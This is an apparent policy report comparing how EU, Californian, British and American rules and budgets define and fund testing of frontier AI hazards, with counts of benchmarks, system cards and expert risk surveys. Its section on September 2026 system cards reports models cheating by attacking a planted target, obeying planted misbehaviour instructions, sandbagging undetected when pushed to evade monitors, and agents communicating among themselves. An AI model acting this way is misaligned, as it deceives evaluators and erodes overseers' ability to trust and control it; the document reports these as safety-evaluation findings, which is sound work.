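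This search still goes beyond what developers had promised voluntarily, at least on Stelling and colleagues' reading of their frameworks. On paper, a signatory now has a process for discovering new domains, and its model evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

The Code is less detailed about how deeply to test. Evaluation teams need adequate time, staff and compute, as well as relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. Independent outside evaluators must normally test for each risk too. A company can skip outside testing if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if its model is no more dangerous in that domain than one already assessed. That comparison includes general ability, so a new flagship model would rarely qualify.

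Beyond this, scrutiny should be "proportionate" to the risk. A company could spend ten times as much on biology as on manipulation and still comply if both assessments were adequate. The Code accepts qualitative risk estimates, such as "moderate", which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether an assessment is adequate.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, gives the definition of catastrophic risk on which the act depends. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single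 incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves both harm on the specified scale and one of the three kinds of conduct. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm alongside the kinds of conduct, which could suggest that any one of them is enough. Under the act, a model that escapes its developer's control does not pose a catastrophic risk if it is unlikely to contribute to harm on that scale.

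California's definition covers CBRN weapons and loss of control much as the EU's does, but it covers cyberattacks more narrowly. The EU's definition includes a model that makes a criminal gang better at hacking, while the second item in California's requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. If a gang closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the risk may fall outside California's definition even if the damage is the same as in an autonomous attack. A developer that tested only for the risks in California's definition would concentrate on autonomous hacking and could neglect the help a model gives skilled people.

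Manipulation counts only where it amounts to a listed crime. A billion-dollar fraud that a model ran by itself would count, because theft includes theft by false pretense, but a propaganda campaign that changed an election result would not. The single-incident rule also excludes harms that build up slowly, however large they become.

The act sets its own baseline for marginal risk by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore dismiss a biological risk if the same advice is in a textbook, but not if it is available only from competitors' chatbots. The effect is similar to that of OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

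The act mostly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally. The act does not prescribe any particular test or set a minimum amount of testing for any domain.

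### How the Commission divided €9.08 million

The AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate models itself, and the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model. To prepare for this, the Commission invited bids for outside help. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five each cover a class of risk, and the sixth covers software and cloud support for testing models as agents, which carry out tasks by using tools and other programs.

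The text of the notice describes the lots but gives no amounts. The total of €9,080,000 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The amounts for each lot come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a blog post by SamuelK (2025), who works in procurement support. His six figures add up exactly to the newsletter's total, which gives them some support but does not confirm each one. The figures are tender values, and the contracts may have cost less.

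| Lot | Amount | Share of the total | Share of the five risk lots | In the EU Code's list? | In California's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.00m | 22.0% | 25.0% | Yes | If the model acts without oversight |
| CBRN | €1.80m | 19.8% | 22.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | €1.80m | 19.8% | 22.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | 13.2% | 15.0% | Yes | Only as fraud or another listed crime |
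| Sociotechnical risks | €1.20m | 13.2% | 15.0% | No | No |
| Agentic evaluation tools | €1.08m | 11.9% | – | – | – |

The amounts are close together. Cyber offence gets the most, but only two-thirds more than manipulation or sociotechnical risks (harms such as bias, discrimination and threats to free speech). If the Commission had divided the money by expected deaths or economic damage, the gaps would probably be much wider, because plausible estimates for different domains can differ by a factor of ten or more. The notice gives no reason for the division. The Commission may have split the money almost evenly because nobody knows where the next euro would do most good, which would be sensible, or because every domain had its supporters, which tends to lead committees to an even split.

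The same money also buys less testing in some domains than in others, because studies with human participants cost more than automated cyber tests. On cost alone, manipulation should have received more money than cyber. The agentic tools widen the gap because they are most useful for testing what models do on computers, which is central to cyber offence and loss of control. If those two domains got all the benefit of the sixth lot, they would account for about 54% of the money.

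The Commission announced the tender before the Code was final, and long before the Hugging Face attack, so the division cannot be a reaction to the attack. The tender also goes beyond the Code by funding work on sociotechnical risks, which signatories have to consider but can leave out after their own analysis. Public money is arguably most useful there, because companies have more freedom to ignore these risks.

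### What the contracts buy, and from whom

In each of the five risk lots, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It then develops tests that stay private to the Commission, adapts existing public ones, and writes a standard procedure for assessing risk. It also briefs the Office regularly on new developments and carries out complex studies on request, including red-teaming and studies of uplift (how much a model helps people do something dangerous).

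The leaders of three lots have been announced. The non-profit research group FAR.AI leads the CBRN work for three years, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

The consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone are doing the cyber work with France's national testing laboratory, and Capgemini leads it, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code, leads the sociotechnical work until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

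The CBRN lot provides €600,000 a year for six organisations. The laboratory trial with novices in summer 2025 used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. At an assumed €20 an hour, paying participants would cost €440,000, about a quarter of the lot's total value, before any spending on staff, reagents or a laboratory. The contract allows for uplift studies, but the AI Office could order very few of that size, so most of the work will have to be risk models, automated tests and smaller studies.

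The money also goes to organisations that already work for other governments or for AI developers. SecureBio (2026) describes its part of the Commission's work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has also tested models for OpenAI. SecureBio will use its existing Virology Capabilities Test in the Commission's assessments. Reusing a skilled team saves time, but if a developer and two governments rely on the same specialists and some of the same questions, their results are less independent than they appear, and an error in a shared test would affect everyone who used it.

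In the other lots, people from different professions will build the risk models. Consultants and a testing laboratory will write the cyber thresholds, while AI safety researchers and biosecurity specialists will write the CBRN ones, so a "high" risk in one lot may not mean the same in another. The notice describes no task that compares the five risks. If the Commission wants to know whether manipulation or cyber should get more funding, the AI Office will have to work that out itself.

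### The British, American and European testers

The British and American governments each have a body that tests frontier models, and both changed their names in 2025. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change dropped some social harms from the institute's focus and added ordinary crime, which few developers' frameworks cover. The institute continued its research on loss of control, although that fits the new name less obviously.

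A contract notice dated October 2025 (AISI, 2025) still uses the British institute's old name, the "Safety" institute, and gives its mission as "minimising the surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The contract was to help AISI buy dangerous-capability tests from outside suppliers and so greatly increase the number it could run. Avoiding surprise is a good reason to test many domains lightly, because a tester who looks only where danger is already established will miss unexpected dangers.

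In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new remit. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence.

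This remit did not name loss of control among its examples, and in mid-2025 that risk was harder to demonstrate than a cyber risk. Since the Hugging Face attack, the risk of a model acting outside its developer's control is much easier to call demonstrable, so the same wording could now support far more work on it. The remit covers influence operations mainly as something a foreign government might do through its own models, which could leave out whether an American model would help someone run a propaganda campaign.

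The British institute has far more money than CAISI. Press reports in 2026 put the institute's total backing at £360 million and CAISI's budget for the year at about $10 million. The British figure covers several years, but even spread over ten it would be £36 million a year, which at about $1.30 to the pound is more than four times CAISI's budget. The Commission's tender comes to about €3 million a year for three years, which pays for contractors but not the AI Office's own staff.

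With $10 million, CAISI has to be more selective than a body with several times as much. A single large human study could take a noticeable part of the year's budget, which gives CAISI a practical reason to prefer automated tests. This favours testing for cyber over manipulation, even if nobody at CAISI considers manipulation less important.

The AI Office in Brussels is limited more by staff than by money. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter endorsed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They cited the British institute as the example to follow. It recruits through its own headhunters, sends people to California to find candidates, and pays technical staff far more than government normally does. The chairs pointed out that it does this without having any regulation to enforce.

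Legal power and testing capacity therefore belong to different bodies. The Commission can investigate a model and ask a provider to restrict it, but it spends modestly on outside expertise. The British institute has much more money but no comparable power over developers, so it depends on them to grant access voluntarily. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, with a much smaller budget. These differences partly explain which domains each body chooses to test. The Commission needs tests for every risk it might have to enforce against, including those for which good tests hardly exist. The British institute could choose more freely. Its first-year preference for work that others were not already doing is the only public rule described here that explicitly directs effort towards neglected domains.

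### The White House's unpublished framework

The White House has not published its August 2026 evaluation framework, so outsiders cannot check which hazard domains it covers, what level of ability would count as dangerous in each, or how testers should divide their time. They also cannot tell whether it follows CAISI's stated preference for demonstrable risks, or whether it gives more weight to cyber and loss of control because of the July attack on Hugging Face.

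Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who saw the exact questions could train their models to do well on them, and detailed biological or nuclear scenarios might help an attacker. The Commission also keeps some of its tests private, but it has published the names of its lots and a description of the tasks. These reveal little that would help an attacker, and they let outsiders argue about whether the priorities make sense. Publishing a list of the American testing domains and a rough division of effort would be similarly safe.

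The secrecy makes it harder for other testers to find gaps. A foundation that wanted to pay for neglected work would need to know what the American government already covers. If it guessed wrong, it might pay for a second set of cyber tests while nobody tested for manipulation, or the reverse.

### The case for a fixed list and the case against

Listing a hazard domain in law can keep companies testing it when they would rather leave it out. Manipulation is the clearest case, because developers disagree about whether to include it, but every company that signs the Code has to assess it. A shared requirement also reduces the competitive disadvantage of testing, since a company that runs a slow study with human participants loses less if its rivals have to assess the same risk. A lasting requirement gives specialists a reason to build teams, because they can expect customers for several years.

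Lists of risks also become outdated. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of the models and developers that the act covers. It does not have to review the act's list of catastrophic risks.

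The Code's search for further risks is meant to solve this problem. It depends on companies' willingness to add to their own obligations and on the AI Office noticing what they miss. The chairs doubted that the Office could do this. They wrote in 2025 that constant urgent deadlines had left nobody assigned to watch the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

The other objection is that companies will do the minimum. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice", and companies can easily treat a minimum as a target. A company that regards manipulation as a nuisance could run an inexpensive automated test, rate the risk "moderate" and do nothing more. The requirement for qualified teams and outside evaluators makes this harder, but only if the AI Office reads the reports critically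 and sometimes repeats the tests. The obligations on the four listed risks also occupy scarce specialists, who are then unavailable to test for a fifth that may turn out to matter more.

The objections are stronger against relying on a legal list alone than against having one. A list can ensure that companies look at a domain, which was the problem with manipulation. It is less suited to deciding how deeply they should look, because the law does not change with each model as the right depth does. There is still little evidence that lists work. The best example is OpenAI's return to covering manipulation in 2026, which so far amounts to little more than a heading.

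## Counts of what is actually tested

Frameworks, laws and budgets record what people intend to test. In 2025, three teams counted published work to find out what people have actually tested. One team counted benchmark questions, another evaluation reports, and the third research papers. None counted hours or money, and all three left out most of the confidential testing for dangerous capabilities.

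### Public benchmark questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the EU's risk list the popular benchmarks cover. From public documents by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, they chose five benchmarks that these companies use, then added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which did not appear in any of the documents. The six contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, makes up 59% of the total, and BBQ, a test for social bias, makes up 30%.

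An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, using the lists in the EU's Code of Practice. Experts labelled 597 of the questions as a check. The model's agreement with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The Code does not link its capabilities and tendencies to its four risks, so Prandi and colleagues decided which ones belonged to each risk.

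| Risk in the EU's Code | Labels counted towards the risk | As a share of all questions | Labels closest to the risk itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 (autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking) |

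The shares are rough, because a question can have several labels. Manipulation appears to be by far the best-covered risk only because its total includes 104,640 labels for hallucination and 56,249 for bias. Most of the hallucination labels come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, but getting a fact wrong doesn't show that a model can manipulate people. The label for manipulation itself applies to about 0.3% of the questions. An official who took manipulation's 88% share at face value might cut funding for manipulation testing, where it is needed most.

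The CBRN total is also uncertain. More than half of it consists of labels for a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", almost all of them on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions. It also labelled 1,852 questions as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of reliability. These near-identical counts suggest that Gemini gave most of the exam the same three labels without distinguishing between questions. The experts' sample included only 30 of the exam's questions, so it was a weak check on this error.

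In the loss-of-control domain, 813 of the 844 labels are for misalignment. Those questions come from philosophy exams and mostly test whether a model knows ethical theories, which doesn't show that it would act on them. No question in the six benchmarks tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. Prandi and colleagues' six benchmarks include no coding tests, which are probably closer to automated AI research than anything in MMLU. They also omit a SecureBio test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the researchers' own survey of company documents. The 17 CBRN labels therefore show that general exams contain little about weapons, but developers may ask their models more than 17 questions about them.

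Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but reply that these tests are not part of a standard public record. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but it does not show how much testing takes place. Their narrower conclusion, that a company cannot show it has met the Code's requirements with public benchmarks alone, is much safer. Correcting labelling errors could raise a count from 17 to 50, but would be unlikely to reveal a large number of questions on evading oversight.

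### What developers report and what they leave to others

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied seven impacts, most of them outside the four main hazard domains: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each impact. A vague mention earned 1, a concrete result with little explanation earned 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it earned 3.

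Developers had an average score of 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The developers' figure seems to include reports published after release, because the quarterly averages for the 186 release reports give an overall average of about 0.56. By the same calculation, sensitive content scored highest in those reports, at about 0.9, and working conditions lowest, at about 0.1.

The gap between developers and outsiders is real but exaggerated by how reports were selected and scored. A developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and it scored zero on every impact it left out. Outside studies were included because a search for a particular impact had found them, and the academic papers among them had to be peer-reviewed. The outsiders' average of 2.64 would be practically impossible if they had also scored zero on every impact they left out. Under these rules, outsiders would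 have come out ahead even if they had done no more work than developers. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a report describes an evaluation and did not judge the evaluation's quality.

Changes over time are more useful because they compare developers with themselves. The average for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Companies had shown they could report energy use and emissions, but most stopped. The trend for bias was less regular. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its earlier models and only vaguely for its latest, but the average for all developers rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. The result for any one quarter therefore depends heavily on which companies released models.

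Ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits help explain the pattern. One participant said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that companies pay more attention to sensitive content because they know how to measure it. A third said that firms already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation, and that bias fits less easily into that view. According to one interviewee, evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten people are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the last remark is some evidence that legal lists can change what companies test.

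Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a similar division between companies and outsiders in research papers. They examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used AI models to help sort them into eight topics. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

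Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of a wider set of papers on generative AI for words connected with particular risks. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, the universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). The universities had 16 papers on what the researchers call behavioural risks, which include persuasion and addictive design, and the companies had 6 out of more than 1,500.

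Some of the study's keywords cover more than one hazard domain. "Behavioural" also covers reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it, and which is closer to loss of control. "Misinformation" covers phishing, which a tester would normally put under cyber. "Manipulation" is not a keyword. The study has no keyword search for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so nobody can use it to rank the four domains. It also excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards.

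Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Their counts also fit a simpler explanation, that companies study what they need to know before a launch and universities study what they can reach from outside. The counts don't show that work on catastrophic risks displaced work on bias, because a developer that wrote less about bias may have moved its staff to biology or may simply have published less. Reuel and colleagues might have tested for displacement, but they excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as outside their scope.

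### Two companies' releases in September 2026

All three counts end by October 2025, and developers have released many models since then. Two system cards from the same week give a more recent picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. These are two configurations of one model, and Fable has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, with a short summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, adds detail about Anthropic's testing.

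| Domain | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with Opus 5 where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Model meets the Critical threshold; attempts to get past its refusals; tests for cheating on hard hacking problems | Several named cyber tests; for Opus 5, five cyber tests |
| Biological weapons | Attempts to get past its refusals | For Opus 5, chemical and biological tests |
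| Loss of control | Tests of obedience to restrictions, deception and contact between agents; simulated use inside the company; tests of whether monitors can catch misbehaviour | Assessment of alignment risk; tests of AI research ability |
| Manipulation | Not mentioned in the safety overview | For Opus 5, election integrity |
| Outsiders named | Gray Swan, on hidden malicious instructions | METR, on AI research; for Opus 5, the UK's AI Security Institute, on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) |

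The July version of Anthropic's written policy has no threshold for cyber or persuasion, but the cards show that the company ran several cyber tests on its models and assessed Opus 5 for election integrity. Counting thresholds would therefore give zero for both domains. Conversely, OpenAI's governance framework lists manipulation, but the safety overview for its strongest model does not mention it.

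Of the overview's seven points, one is about cyber and three are about alignment and monitoring models for misbehaviour. The other three cover attempts to get past the model's refusals, its conduct in browsers and at work, and harmful requests. None of them mentions biological weapons. OpenAI's policy requires it to measure that domain at every covered deployment, so the omission probably reflects what was new about Astra rather than what OpenAI tested. The overview shows what OpenAI thought readers should know first, which in September 2026 was cyber and loss of control.

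The loss-of-control tests in the card are the clearest change since the 2025 counts. In one, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment. Attacking the planted target counts as cheating. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra did so in none. Another test left models alone with a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. OpenAI warns that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

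OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company with Astra in place of Sol, to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work. The more serious flags fell by about half. Testers did not write these tasks as test questions, so a benchmark count like that of Prandi and colleagues would leave them out.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) found that safety evaluations mainly tested what a model can do. It recommended also testing how people interact with a system and how the system affects society, because a capability causes harm only in some contexts. Much of the Astra card is now about what the model tends to do in realistic settings, including workplace software and long conversations about mental health. The people in those conversations are simulated, so the tests cannot show how a conversation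 affects the user. Effects on society are even harder to test before a release.

### Why the number of tests is a poor guide to effort

Counting test items can misrepresent the effort behind them. The 2025 biology trial would count as only five tasks, but its participants spent more than 20,000 hours on it. If a specialist needs two hours to write and check each multiple-choice question, a set of 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, less than a tenth of that time, although a virologist's hour costs more than a novice's.

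The unit of counting can reverse a ranking even within one document. OpenAI's replay of company work was a single experiment with more than 54,000 tasks. Another experiment in the card, which OpenAI calls "very simple", gives a model a question that requires a web search, withholds the search tool, and checks whether the model admits it can't search. The replay probably has far more tasks than everything else in the alignment section, but it counts the same as the search test if the unit is experiments. Neither count measures how many people worked on the replay or for how long.

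Testers have the most reason to withhold details in biology, followed by cyber, so counts of public material understate testing most in those domains. Persuasion experiments are usually safe to publish because they reveal little that advertisers don't already know. The same low public count is therefore stronger evidence of neglect for manipulation than for biology.

Many public benchmarks also have nothing to do with safety decisions. They were designed to measure knowledge or reasoning, and researchers use them to compare methods and write papers. MMLU makes up more than half of the questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, yet a developer seems unlikely to delay a release because of an MMLU score.

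Even a good safety test stops being useful when every new model passes it. OpenAI dropped two older tests for hidden malicious instructions because recent models had reached the top of the scale. It still reported HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, for completeness, though it believes the benchmark is nearing the point where differences between models are mostly noise. Someone counting tests would give all three the same weight as a test whose result OpenAI cannot predict.

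Some tests matter beyond their own domain. OpenAI found that Astra can sandbag (hide its ability) without detection when testers push it to evade its monitors. If a model did this without being pushed, its low scores in biology and cyber would be unreliable too. Another month of work on sandbagging could raise confidence in the biology results more than another thousand biology questions would, but a count by domain would put all of that work under loss of control.

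A developer may also rely on tests of an earlier model. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and it found no new worrying alignment properties in Opus 5. Reusing an assessment is a sensible way to save scarce expert time when the newer model is no stronger in the relevant domain. But "overall" is a loose standard, because a model can be weaker on average and better at chemistry. A reader who counts the tests in each model card cannot easily tell whether the developer relied on earlier tests or left a domain untested.

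### Which domains are thin, and by which count

Manipulation appears to receive little testing by every count that covers it, excluding questions on hallucination and bias. Public benchmarks contain a few hundred questions on it, company researchers publish very little about it, and OpenAI leaves it out of the overview for Astra. Anthropic's work on election integrity is an exception, but elections are only one setting in which a model might manipulate people. Large private persuasion studies by companies would change this assessment, but they seem unlikely because companies have less reason for secrecy here than in biology.

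Only public benchmarks cover biology and cyber thinly. Developers and outside specialists test both domains in ways that Prandi and colleagues did not count, and some of that work, such as the laboratory trial, is among the most expensive testing anyone does. The benchmark count also combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one label, CBRN. Biological testing may well be extensive and nuclear testing minimal, as OpenAI's decision to keep nuclear weapons out of its routine measurements suggests.

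Loss of control had almost no coverage in the 2025 benchmark count, but it now makes up much of OpenAI's published testing. Part of the difference comes from method, since tests for loss of control don't look like exam questions. The coverage is also uneven. The benchmark count found nothing on collusion between models, and OpenAI is still developing its tests for contact between agents. None of the measurements in that part of OpenAI's card covers communication between agents that work for the same user, which OpenAI had already noticed in its internal testing.

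Outside the four domains, the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators receive the least coverage. They appear in only 8% of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined, and outsiders have published almost nothing about them. More testing would not help much, because experiments on a model cannot reveal what a moderator earned. Environmental impact is similarly hard to assess, since outsiders need to know how much compute a company used and where its data centres are. For both, a regulator would learn more by requiring companies to disclose this information than by paying for evaluations.

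## How experts and institutions rank the threats

A lack of tests is a problem only in a dangerous domain, so test counts mean little without an estimate of the danger. Several groups have sought such estimates through expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities or severity ratings from specialists, and research institutes have published lists of priority threats. Most of these sources rank harms to public information and democracy higher than developers' frameworks do. They are less useful for ranking biology against cyber, because the broadest survey put both into one category.

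### Ratings of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 24 risks by 272 experts from 37 countries. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

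For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale, published by MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the most severe. They answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts.

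| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
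| Environmental harm | Below the top five | 17% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | Below the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, but individual experts disagreed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. The five highest average severity scores are within 0.05 points of each other, too close to rank with confidence.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Even with mitigations, it gave all 24 at least a 5% chance. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure, and they point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

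The scale probably raised the figures, because $100 billion in losses is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with roughly $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would equal about $8 trillion, or about eighty times the financial threshold. An expert thinking of fraud and another thinking of a pandemic could both choose "catastrophic" while imagining harms of very different sizes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

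The categories are a bigger problem for anyone trying to divide tests. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, persuasion, cyber offence, weapons design and self-proliferation, so it spans all four main hazard domains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to cause harm, whether with a pathogen, malware or an autonomous weapon. One expert quoted in NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps* cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine to support a rating in this category. A high score here could therefore reflect worry about a kind of weapon that developers don't test for.

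Mitigations changed the order. They cut the figure for competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to release AI) by ten percentage points. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that environmental harm fell only from 17% to 12%, which put it level with weapons and dangerous capabilities. A higher starting figure has more room to fall, so the larger drops don't necessarily mean that those risks are easier to reduce. The scenario also did not specify any measures, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

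The survey also asked all respondents, whatever their expertise, to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Disinformation and loss of consensus reality both overlap with harmful manipulation, which the Frontier Model Forum left off its consensus list in the same year. "False information" in the table above is a poorer match because it refers to errors that AI systems spread inadvertently.

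The panel may be more worried than experts in general. Of the 826 people invited directly by the researchers or nominated by colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. Europe and North America supplied 79% of the panel, so the averages are weak evidence of how experts elsewhere would rank the risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the data or the analysis. The panel named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, and two of the paper's many contributing authors work at the bank, but two people could hardly have produced that result in a panel of this size.

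### Research priorities: importance times tractability

A funder also needs to know how much progress money can buy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about this by inviting 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 responded, between December 2024 and March 2025, and they rated just the areas they knew.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score each area out of 25.

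| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| CBRN evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
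| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

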